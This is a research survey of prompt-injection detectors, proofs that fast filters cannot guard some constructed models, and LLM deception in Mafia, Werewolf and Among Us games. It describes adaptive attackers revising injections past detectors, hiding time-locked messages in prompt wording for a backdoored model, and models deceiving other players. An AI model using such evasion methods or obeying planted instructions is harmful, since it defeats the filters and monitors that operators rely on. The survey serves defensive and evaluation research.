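When Akhi added 24 encoded and split attacks, types that had been missing from the training data, accuracy on a test with the remaining attacks of those types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. But the classifier had apparently learned to treat encoding itself as hostile. On a further set of encoded prompts with new formats, it caught 96.0% of the attacks, up from 23.3%, but also flagged 90.7% of the harmless prompts, up from 8.0%. The training data had contained no harmless encoded text to counter this shortcut.

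The DeBERTa-v3 detector in *PIDS-Bench* caught 98.7% of disguised attacks. The paper's detectors seem to do much better against disguise, but Shire and Kim had included the same kinds of disguise in the training data, so the result agrees with Akhi's. Changing the subject of the text led to both missed attacks and false alarms. DistilBERT, another small model they trained, caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in the vocabulary of programming. On legal text, it caught 99.2% of attacks but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless passages.

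Liu's comparison of 15 detectors shows that a detector's score on one benchmark can reveal little about its score on another. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless text, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of e-mails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its published training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. The data also included many of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of tool results. Training on the wording of these attacks did not help PIGuard detect them inside tool results, where it caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen as prompts and 55.8% of those it had not.

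Length can have the same effect as format. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long inputs such as papers under review and résumés. Two flagged every document, with or without an attack, and two flagged none.

### Small trained detectors against large prompted models

The largest direct comparison is *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 38,675 injections, most of them from real web pages that a deployed browser agent had read. It placed each injection in a rewritten page and kept a copy of that page without the injection, so a detector can't score well by noticing that attacked pages tend to cover different subjects from harmless ones.

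They trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a detector with 0.8 billion parameters, on 29,500 of these pairs and tested it and 16 prompted models on the rest. The table shows some results for HTML pages. The catch rates follow from the accuracy and false positive rates that Chen and colleagues report.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
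| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | about 11% | 1.4% |

The small detector performed best and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading models. General ability mattered among the prompted models, because the smallest ones either missed most attacks or flagged a large share of harmless pages.

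The comparison favors BrowseSafe-Guard in two ways. Its training pages came from the same process as the test pages, and the prompted models were given neither examples from that process nor the user's task. The attacks may also be easier to detect than average. Pages usually entered the collection because an existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged them, and a majority of three large models then had to confirm the injection, so the test would rarely include an attack that current models cannot recognize.

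BrowseSafe-Guard was also less accurate on pages in other formats. Some agents read Markdown, a simplified text version, or the accessibility tree, an outline meant for screen readers. On Markdown, it caught 94% of attacks and flagged 7.4% of harmless pages. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 0.9% of harmless pages, but it also reduced detection to about 84% of attacks. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best text format and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three text formats counted, but combining formats this way also combines their false alarms. On screenshots, a separate image version of BrowseSafe-Guard did far better than the four prompted models tested.

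There is less evidence on attacks in languages other than English. Chen and colleagues record dozens of languages, and in 24.4% of pairs the injection shares no language with its page. But English appears in 89% of the injections, so the overall scores mostly measure detection of attacks in English. *PIDS-Bench* is entirely in English, and Akhi's test has only eight attacks in other languages.

Liu's results also favor small detectors with suitable training. Two prompted models with 7 and 8 billion parameters received the user's request along with each tool result. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught 57.4% and 55.3% of the attacks in AgentDojo, while the Horizon-Labs detector, with 308 million parameters, caught 82.2%. A prompted model can still do better on unfamiliar material. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a large model had a higher AUROC than three dedicated detectors on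 a mixture of benchmarks. But none of the four caught more than 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, which is too few for an automatic filter.

A model that recognizes an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues had 15 of the prompted models carry out the users' tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection at least partly, it had flagged the same page when asked only to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6%. A separate check can therefore help even if the same model is both detector and agent, as long as the operator acts on what it flags.

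### Attackers who revise their instructions

All the detection rates so far come from static tests, and Shire and Kim, Akhi, Liu and Rai did not test adaptive attackers. In a small test by Munirathinam, a detector that compares text with known attacks caught 19 of 20 attacks before the attacker adapted to it and none of 20 afterward. When the attacker adapted to a different detector, a combination of several detectors still caught all 20 attacks, but the attacker had not adapted to the combination.

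Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test on seven agents that had no separate detector. In each of 1,024 tasks, an automated attacker started with an injection from the benchmark and could revise it after each failure, up to 64 attempts in all. The original injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the agent. With revision, the success rate rose to 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, and 95.4% against Kimi K2, the least resistant.

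They then put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of one agent, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and repeated the attack.

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of pages containing the original injections. Given 64 attempts, the attacker found a version that got past it and achieved the goal in 82.8% of tasks. Attacks that required the agent to act, such as by changing stored data, were harder than those that only altered its answer, but two thirds of them still succeeded.

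This attacker received a detailed review of the agent's behavior after every failure. Someone who plants text on a public page usually gets no such feedback, though an attacker with access to the same agent could test attacks privately. The detector slows this testing, raising the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, counting each failed search as 64 attempts.

Whether that delay is worth the lost work depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Suppose one task in 1,000 faces an attacker with 64 attempts. By these figures, for every 1,000 tasks, the detector would cause about 66 harmless ones to fail and prevent about 0.09 successful attacks, or roughly 700 failed tasks for each attack prevented. An operator might accept that many failures to protect a bank transfer, but probably not to protect a summary of the news.

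## Two proofs about the limits of detection

An automated attacker given 64 attempts got past a specialized detector of planted instructions in most tasks. The developers could train the detector on those attacks and test it again, but repeating this would never establish whether a detector can stop every attack. Researchers have therefore also used proofs to study the question. One proof, about altered images, shows that building a detector nobody can fool is nearly as hard as building a classifier nobody can fool. Another uses cryptography to construct models that no fast filter can protect.

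### Robust detectors and robust classifiers

Small changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make an image classifier label a cat as a truck. Making classifiers resist such changes has proved very hard. Many researchers therefore turned to detecting altered pictures and refusing to label them, which looked easier.

Tramèr (2022) compared detection with classification in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. A classifier must label every input. A detector, in this setting, is a classifier that may also reject an input instead of labeling it. Robustness is always relative to a distance ε (epsilon), the farthest an attacker may move an input.

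- A classifier is *robust* at distance ε on a clean input if it gives the right label to that input and to every other input within ε of it.
- A detector is *robust* at distance ε on a clean input if it gives the right label to that input, and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within ε of it.

The detector must accept the clean input, since otherwise it could be perfectly robust by rejecting everything. The *robust risk* is the share of clean inputs on which a system is not robust. Both definitions cover every input within the distance, so they describe the strongest possible adaptive attacker, who finds a mistake whenever one exists.

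The theorem starts from any detector with a robust risk of β at distance ε. It shows how to build from it a classifier with a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier takes three steps:

1. It runs the detector on the input. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier outputs the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that one.
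3. If the search finds nothing, the classifier guesses.

Suppose that the clean inputs are two points on a number line, 0 in class A and 10 in class B. The detector labels everything within 1 of 0 as A and everything within 1 of 10 as B, and rejects the rest. It is robust at ε = 8, because an attacker who starts at 0 can reach any point from −8 to 8, and the detector accepts only those between −1 and 1, which it labels correctly. The same holds for an attacker who starts at 10. The new classifier should then be robust at distance 4.

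| Input | Detector | Accepted points within 4 | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | no search needed | A |
| 3.5 | rejects | −0.5 to 1, all A | A |
| 6.5 | rejects | 9 to 10.5, all B | B |
| 5 | rejects | 1 (A) and 9 (B) | A or B |

The detector rejects 3.5, but the only accepted points within 4 of it are labeled A, so the classifier can recover the right label. The ambiguous result for 5 does not contradict the theorem, because 5 is more than 4 away from both clean inputs.

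The proof looks at what must have happened if the classifier mislabels an altered input that lies within ε/2 of a clean one.

- *The detector accepted the altered input and gave it the wrong label.* The detector then made a mistake within ε of the clean input.
- *The search found an accepted input with the wrong label.* That input is at most ε/2 from the altered one, which is at most ε/2 from the clean one. It is therefore within ε of the clean input, and the detector mislabeled it.
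- *The search found nothing.* The clean input itself lies within the search range, so the detector must have rejected it, which also counts as a failure.

So whenever the classifier fails on a clean input, the detector fails on it too, which means the classifier's robust risk cannot be higher than the detector's.

The same pattern appears in codes that protect messages against noise. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid word into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer valid word. In general, a code can detect about twice as many errors as it can correct.

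Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every input that has a differently labeled input within ε/2 of it. On the number line, if a classifier labels everything below 5 as A and the rest as B, the resulting detector rejects everything from 1 up to 9, which is almost exactly the gap in the original example.

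If computing time is ignored, allowing a defender to reject inputs therefore at most doubles the distance over which it can handle attacks. This result compares detecting an attack with withstanding it, not with producing it. But it removes one reason to expect detection to be easy, which is that a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, without working out the right answer.

### Fourteen image detectors

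The amount of computation matters in practice, because the classifier may have to search an enormous number of inputs. A picture of 32 by 32 colored pixels has 3,072 values. Moving each value one step up, one step down or not at all gives 3^3,072 pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. Nobody can run such a search, so a good detector does not provide a usable robust classifier.

Tramèr instead used the theorem to check whether published results were plausible. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color pictures, training against attacks produces classifiers that resist every attack on the pictures they trained on but fail on new ones. Nobody knows how to use extra computing power to make classifiers more robust on CIFAR-10,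 so a classifier that did much better would be surprising even if it were impractically slow.

The check covered 14 published detectors. For each one, Tramèr calculated the robust accuracy (1 minus the robust risk) that the developers' results implied. Where they had reported separate error rates, he added the rates of missed attacks, false alarms and labeling errors, then subtracted the total from 100%. For example, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues missed up to 19% of attacks, wrongly flagged up to 20% of clean pictures and mislabeled 5%, so its robust accuracy was at least 56%. The theorem implies that a classifier with that robust accuracy exists at half the distance, but the best known classifier reached only 10% there.

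Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known. Tramèr describes the implied robustness as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most of the twelve. A detector by Miller and colleagues implied a robust accuracy of 75%, while the best classifier had 30%. In the least striking case, the implied accuracy was 7% and the best classifier had 5%. None of the developers had mentioned that their results implied a breakthrough in classification.

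Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on handwritten digits, where their claim was impossible on its face. They allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could recognize as altered.

Static testing likely explains most of these results. Nearly all the developers had shown that their detectors caught certain fixed attacks and concluded that they would catch all attacks. A few had tried adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. Other researchers later broke many of the detectors completely.

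Results that come with a mathematical guarantee, and so can't be overstated, look very different. In these results, detectors did about as well as the theorem predicts from the classifiers. The best guaranteed classifier at one distance had a robust accuracy of 39%, and the best guaranteed detector at twice that distance had 37%. When both distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

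### Text has no obvious distance

The proof works with any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. One such measure for text is the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Suppose a spam filter can answer "spam", "honest" or "somebody has tampered with this", and is robust to four changed characters. It can then be turned into a filter that uses only the first two answers and is robust to two changed characters.

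However, the number of characters changed is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Inserting the word "not" reverses an instruction, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. Distance could instead be the smallest number of paraphrasing steps between two texts, which also obeys the triangle inequality. But nobody can list all the steps that preserve meaning, and attackers have no reason to stop after a fixed number of them. Many attacks on language models also have no clean original, because an attacker can write a jailbreak or planted instruction from scratch.

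Removing the limit on distance does not work either, because an attacker who may change anything can repaint a stop sign as a yield sign. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture, makes this point and describes a method by Goldwasser and colleagues that does not use distances and instead lets the defender abstain. The defender checks whether any two rules that fit all the training examples disagree about the new input, and abstains if they do. Otherwise, all the rules that fit the examples give the same answer, and the true rule is one of them.

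Suppose the defender knows that some cutoff on the number line separates A from B, and has seen only that 0 is an A and 10 is a B. Cutoffs of 2 and 5 both fit these examples but give 3.5 different labels, so the defender abstains. Every cutoff that fits makes 12 a B, so the defender labels it B. The method requires that the true rule be among those the defender considers, and it needs more examples when those rules are more flexible. A large neural network can fit almost any labeling, so a defender using one would presumably abstain on nearly everything unfamiliar.

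Tramèr's habit of asking what else a claim would imply carries over most directly to text. A detector that caught every possible prompt injection could always tell whose instructions an agent should follow, and an agent with that ability would hardly need the detector. This argument is an analogy, not a theorem, and it applies only to perfect detectors. Imperfect detectors can still help, since Chen and colleagues tested models that often followed injections the same models could flag when asked.

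### Puzzles that are quick to make and slow to solve

The cryptographic proof relies on the difference in computing power between a filter and the model it guards, not on distance. It therefore bears directly on whether a weaker detector can supervise a stronger system.

Its main tool is the *time-lock puzzle*, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages to the future. Anyone can lock a message quickly, but unlocking it takes a computer a chosen amount of time. In their design, the solver takes a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a number n. Every squaring needs the result of the previous one, so adding processors does not speed up the work.

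The maker has a shortcut, because n is the product of two prime numbers that only the maker knows. A toy puzzle with n = 3 × 11 = 33, r = 2 and t = 5 shows the two routes:

- *The solver* squares five times and gets 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4.
- *The maker* calculates (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The answer is 2 raised to the power 2^5 = 32, and because 32 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 20, the maker can use 12 as the exponent instead. 2^12 is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33.

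The shortcut saves no work in this example, but if t were a million, the solver would have to square a million times, while the maker's exponent would still be below 20. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can find them from n.

No one has proved that a solver without the primes has to do all the squarings. Cryptographers assume it because decades of work have produced no faster method on ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer would break this design. Other designs use problems that may be hard even for quantum computers, but it is an open question whether the proof below works with them.

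### Prompts that no fast filter can recognize

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that reads each prompt and either blocks it or passes it to a language model. The filter's developers may train it by sending the model as many test prompts as they like, but the filter cannot observe the model's internal workings. It also has to let innocent prompts through.

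Their main theorem takes any source of innocent prompts, provided that the prompts vary enough. If time-lock puzzles of the kind just described are secure, then there exist an attacker and a model for which three things hold:

- The attacker's prompts make the model give harmful answers.
- On nearly all innocent prompts, the model behaves exactly like an ordinary one.
- No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones, except by a negligible margin over guessing.

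A filter that flags 1% of innocent prompts would catch only about 1% of these attacks, and its AUROC would be close to 0.5. Lowering the threshold to catch more attacks would block innocent prompts at the same rate.

The proof relies on the freedom people have in wording a prompt. An innocent writer chooses among many acceptable wordings more or less at random. The attacker instead locks a message inside a puzzle and uses the puzzle's digits to choose the wording. Anyone without the time to solve the puzzle cannot tell it from random digits, so the prompt looks like any other. The special model recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it, and obeys the message inside.

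Suppose the model can take 1,000,000 computing steps in sequence and the filter 1,000. The attacker needs only a few thousand steps to make a puzzle that takes 500,000 squarings to solve. The filter runs out of steps after 0.2% of the work, which reveals practically nothing, while the model finishes with half its steps left. If the operator gives the filter 600,000 steps, the attacker can switch to a puzzle that takes 900,000 squarings. Only a filter with about as many steps as the model could solve every puzzle the model can solve.

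The theorem is weaker than this example suggests. It covers only filters whose running time is below some fixed power of the model's, such as the square root (1,000 steps for a model that takes 1,000,000). It doesn't cover a filter that runs for a tenth as long as the model, though that filter would also fail if squaring has no shortcut at all.

The relevant limit is the number of steps run in sequence, not the number of parameters. Marinov and Fitzgerald explain that a filter can run any number of checks in parallel without getting closer to solving the puzzle. A model ten times as large as its filter does much of its extra work in parallel, so the gap in sequential steps between them may be small. The gap may be very large between a filter that gives an immediate verdict and a model that generates thousands of words of reasoning.

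The attack also depends on innocent prompts varying enough to hide a puzzle. A service that accepts only 100 fixed requests gives an attacker fewer than seven binary digits, which is far too few. If an ordinary writer's free choices amount to two binary digits per word, a puzzle of 6,000 binary digits would need a prompt of 3,000 words. A system can therefore defeat this attack by restricting the format of its input, as websites do to keep harmful code out of comments, but a general chatbot could not restrict its users that far.

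An operator might also rewrite each prompt before the model reads it, which could scramble the hidden message. Ball and colleagues extend the theorem to such filters, but only for edits that a watermark can survive. A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies the model that wrote a text. No known watermark survives every edit, so the theorem does not rule out a filter that rephrases prompts thoroughly.

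Two other versions of the theorem apply to far stronger filters, including ones that run longer than the model. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and in the other, the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to it. As long as standard encryption is secure, no feasible amount of computing helps the filter in either case. But both versions require a model that cooperates with attackers.

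### Outputs whose harm nobody can see

The second main theorem of Ball and colleagues is about filters that read the model's answer, which have more information than filters that read only the prompt. For every ordinary model whose answers vary enough, there is another model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some measure of harm. No efficient filter can tell these outputs from the ordinary model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

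The strength of this result comes from its measure of harm, a function that gives each output a number, with 0 for a harmless output. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this function, although both may have been trained on examples of harmful and harmless outputs. Ball and colleagues describe it as nature's own evaluation of what happens once somebody acts on an output. Evaluating the function may take far more computing power than either the model or the filter has.

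In the proof, the second model writes ordinary-looking text with a puzzle hidden in its wording, this time one that takes too long for the filter to solve. The output's harm is defined by the message inside the puzzle. The theorem therefore assumes a kind of harm that no one can recognize in time by reading the text. Ball and colleagues openly accept this assumption, since a filter would be easy to build if harm were easy to recognize. Their example of such harm is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics.

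That example is realistic, but it differs from the construction in the proof. A reader who knew the business could find the problem in the plan by thinking through its consequences, and this would not necessarily take longer than a filter can run. In the construction, the text does no harm until someone spends a long time unlocking it. If the text hides a recipe for a weapon, that person would be a user who wants the recipe and is willing to wait. A chatbot operator might reasonably worry about such a user, but a company that checks a plan before carrying it out would not be harmed by a message that none of its staff can read.

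*LLM Censorship* (2023), by Glukhov and colleagues, had already reached a similar conclusion by another route. It argued that filtering outputs by their meaning can be impossible, partly because the problem can be undecidable, like the halting problem, and partly because a model can encrypt its answer for a user who holds the key. The time-lock construction doesn't need a shared key, because the user only has to spend more time than the filter.

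In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) found the output theorem's weak point in the same place. The proof replaces the standard of harm along with the model, rather than keeping the standard fixed and finding a model that violates it undetected. The new standard and model communicate through a channel that the filter can't read. If a computer could evaluate the standard in reasonable time, the standard would itself be a filter.

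Villa and colleagues also object that the second model violates what they call completeness, the requirement that a system behave acceptably when nobody is attacking it. The objection is sound if the danger comes from users and the developer can trust the model. It is weaker when the operator suspects the model itself, because an untrustworthy model may fail that requirement without anyone noticing.

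### What follows for real systems

Ball and colleagues concluded in 2025 that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. On this view, developers cannot make a powerful but untrusted model safe by surrounding it with filters. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) described the results even more strongly, as ones that should "always hold for any filter-based alignment system".

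The theorems show only that some models exist that no fast outside filter can protect. They don't show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to jailbreaks, as Marinov and Fitzgerald make explicit in their notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch, one of the researchers behind the theorems. The model in the proof is a new one that someone has deliberately wrapped around an ordinary model. Nobody has shown that a chatbot trained in the usual way would extract a puzzle from the wording of a prompt, solve it and obey the result.

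Ball and colleagues answer the charge that their model is contrived partly by pointing out that weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial have repeatedly become real. For instance, experts had regarded a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason to take an odd construction seriously, but a single case chosen after the event does not show how often such constructions lead to real attacks.

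Another answer is that a regulator who cannot inspect a company's model needs a filter that works for every model the company might supply. One counterexample is enough to show that no such filter exists. Testing would not help either, since the model in the construction behaves normally on nearly every innocent prompt. The theorem's most practical lesson seems to be that an outsider who can only send prompts and read answers cannot certify that a fast filter makes an unknown model safe.

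Experiments provide a third, weaker answer. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, tested two small open filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard missed 34% of them and ShieldGemma missed 79%. Disguising the prompts raised the share that Llama Guard missed to between 66% and 88%. A related attack also worked on several deployed chatbots.

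These results confirm that a filter can miss what a more capable model understands, but not that such misses are unavoidable. The disguises were far simpler than a time-lock puzzle, and a better filter might have recognized them. Anthropic's final classifiers used much less compute than the model they guarded, yet red teamers found only one high-risk jailbreak. The theorem applies equally to good and bad filters, so it cannot explain such a large difference in how well they perform.

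The conference version no longer has the phrase about intelligence and judgment in its title, abstract or conclusions. It argues that filtering requires access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's own, and that developers must therefore spend at least as much on safety as on capability. This claim is more precise but still goes beyond the theorems. They show that a filter can fail if it is both fast and outside the model, but not that a defender needs both equal resources and inside access.

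Ball and colleagues question whether it makes sense to build a filter with the same resources as the untrusted model. They argue that anyone who had such a filter could use it in place of the model, and that someone would still have to make sure the filter was safe. Their argument is directed at a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to monitor AI systems that act with a "Scientist AI", which explains the world but pursues no goals. If the monitor has to be as intelligent as the system it watches, Ball and colleagues see little reason to keep that system.

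That argument equates computing power with skill. A model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to produce them, so a filter that uses as much computing power as the model may still be unable to do the model's job. A filter that can only answer yes or no also has fewer ways to cause harm than an agent that sends e-mails and runs programs. Villa and colleagues proved that a system with separate parts for producing and checking answers is secure if each part is secure for its own task. Their result separates judgment from intelligence, but they expect the checking part to be about as complex as the producing part, and cite the impossibility result as a sign that this may be inevitable. The result also leaves open how to build a secure checker.

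The theorems do not cover detectors that read a model's internals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes separate guard models as the best protection available to someone with only outside access, but unable to observe what happens inside the model. In the construction for prompts, a copy of the model's weights alone would not help a fast filter, because the model contains no secret and the filter would still not have time to solve the puzzle. But the model has to unlock the harmful message before it can obey it, so a detector that reads the model's activations at that moment could use the unlocked message without repeating the computation.

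A probe like Anthropic's can therefore use very little compute and still fall outside the impossibility result. The theorems do not guarantee that such a probe would recognize the message. Someone who designed a model to deceive might also make it represent the message in a form the probe was not trained on. A proof about such probes would need assumptions about how models store information.

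## Language models that lie and catch liars in social deduction games

Social deduction games let researchers watch ordinary models deceive each other, rather than the specially constructed models in the cryptographic proofs. In Mafia, Werewolf and Among Us, a few players secretly receive a hostile role, and the rest try to identify them.

Researchers assign the roles in social deduction games, so they know which players have a reason to deceive. They can also have the same model play the liar in some games and the lie-catcher in others, and score it separately in each role. This directly tests whether a model is better at catching lies than telling them. The liars can also respond to accusations, which a static test doesn't allow.

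### Separate ratings for deception and detection

In *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), language models play a text version of the game of the same name, with five crewmates and two impostors on a spaceship. Crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks, while impostors pretend to do the same and kill crewmates when they can. If someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by ejecting both impostors or finishing all their tasks. The impostors win by killing enough crewmates or lasting until the game ends at 50 steps.

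The models received the rules but no examples of how to deceive, and they came up with their own ploys. One impostor that had just killed a crewmate decided to call an emergency meeting to draw attention elsewhere.

To score the models, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used the *Elo rating*, a number familiar from chess that predicts from past results how often one player beats another. If an impostor has rating R and the crewmates' ratings average C, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

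E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400)).

Each model has a deception rating, based on its results as an impostor, and a detection rating, based on its results as a crewmate. Both start at 1500. After a game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the impostor's chance of winning as predicted from the ratings. If an impostor rated 1600 faces crewmates who average 1500, E is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64. A win then adds 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points. A loss subtracts more, about 20.5 points, because it was less likely.

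Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with players chosen at random from 18 models. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others. They had no similar lead in detecting deception, and smaller models and models without reasoning training did about as well at it as the frontier models of early 2025. Newer models also tended to be better than older ones at deceiving, but not at detecting deception.

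Another 400 games paired two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4, in all four combinations of roles. Llama won more often as the impostors and Phi-4 as the crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso took this as more evidence that progress favors deception, though the Mafia results in the next section suggest the opposite. The two models also come from different companies and differ in much besides size, so size may not explain the result.

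### What a crewmate's rating measures

The ratings show that reasoning models' skills lean further toward deception than the average model's, but not that any model deceives better than it detects. Deception and detection ratings come from different contests, so a 1600 in one can't be compared directly with a 1500 in the other. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso instead drew a line through the average model and checked which models fell above it. But some models will fall above such a line however good or bad models are at detection in general.

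A model's win rate against itself would not show whether catching liars is easier than lying either, because it depends on the game's rules. If the crewmates had fewer tasks, they would win more often without getting any better at spotting liars.

Team size also hides differences in detection. Suppose a team is as strong as the average of its members, and one model is 100 points better than the rest in both roles. That model adds 50 points to a team of two impostors but only 20 to a team of five crewmates. Differences between models would then look two and a half times as large for deception as for detection. In the chart that compares the two, the ratings span about 300 points for deception and 150 for detection, so team size alone could explain the narrower range. A 20-point advantage also raises the chance of winning by only about 3 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from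 luck in the roughly 570 crewmate seats each model filled.

The match between Llama and Phi-4 avoids this problem, since one model played every member of a team. However, the crewmates in both experiments could win without identifying anyone. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using a three-dimensional version of Among Us built in Minecraft, with six crewmates and two impostors. In each of 192 matches, one of two models played both sides. The crewmates won 105 matches, 98 by finishing their tasks and only seven by voting out the impostors. When GPT-4.1-mini played, the crewmates never won by voting.

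In a larger tournament by the same team, with 12 models and 1,152 matches, models that won often as impostors also tended to win often as crewmates (a correlation of 0.71). This seems to conflict with the idea that models are improving only at deception. But if crewmates won mostly by completing tasks in this tournament too, the correlation may reflect only that some models are better at the game.

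Winning as an impostor also takes more than lying well. In a subset that Ahn and colleagues examined, the three most successful impostor models faked tasks 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three least successful. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), another experiment with the game, describes deceptive talk as more a defensive strategy than a winning one. The Among Us ratings are therefore good evidence that reasoning models make stronger impostors, but weak evidence that their ability to detect lies has not improved.

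### Finding the liars in a transcript

Mafia has no tasks, so players can judge each other only by the conversation, the votes and the killings. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o played all ten players in each of 35 games, with two of the players as mafia. GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, then read each transcript with the roles removed and named two suspects. It did the same for 28 games between people.

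The table shows how often at least one of the detector's suspects was guilty, by the number of days of the game it could read. Random guesses would succeed about 38% of the time in the model games and 40% in the human ones.

| Transcript up to | Games between models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
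| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |

On average, the detector found at least one mafia member in 52% of the model transcripts and 59% of the human ones, and both members in 8% and 13%, respectively. Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people.

The evidence for this is thin. The widest gap based on more than a few games is on the first day, with 11 successes in 35 games against 13 in 28, a difference chance could easily produce. The averages count the same game several times, and the order reverses on the fourth day. The transcripts also differ in length. By the paper's averages, a game between models contains about 29,500 words and a game between people about 430. Kao and colleagues argue that length can't have overwhelmed the detector, because it did better when it had more days to read. But extra days add evidence as well as words, so this doesn't show that 29,500 words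 are as easy to search as 430.

A detector in these games also has to recognize innocent players. In one game, GPT-4-Turbo accused a bystander partly for acting defensively and directing suspicion at others, which honest players also do when accused. A detector may therefore score low because the bystanders sounded guilty rather than because the mafia lied well.

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Werewolf that 12 models played in Chinese. It compares ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers. It leaves out special roles, such as the seer, who learns one player's allegiance each night, because players in those roles talk about different things. A simple classifier could tell villagers from the honest special roles 89.8% of the time, though neither group had a hostile role to hide. A detector could therefore score well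 on Werewolf by recognizing special roles, without detecting lies.

Wolves used slightly more words that express certainty than villagers did, and also slightly more that express uncertainty. They also used more emotional words, but that difference disappeared when Cui and colleagues removed a single word from their list, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". On a scale from 0 to 3, human raters who did not know the roles scored wolves 0.42 points higher than villagers for excessive self-defense and 0.32 points higher for presenting themselves as fair or reliable.

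These signs are real but weak. Five models judged from a single statement whether the speaker was a wolf or a villager, and they were right 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody checked whether the statements were true. Since wolves can state facts and villagers can be wrong, the signs are evidence of the wolf's role rather than of lying.

### Suspicion of players who tell the truth

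In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to measure lying statement by statement. Models played Werewolf, and after each statement the speaker recorded whether it was deceptive and the other players judged it. The results should be read with caution because the paper contradicts itself. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31% of the werewolves' turns, while the body reports 324 analyzed events, with speakers labeling 69.4% of statements deceptive.

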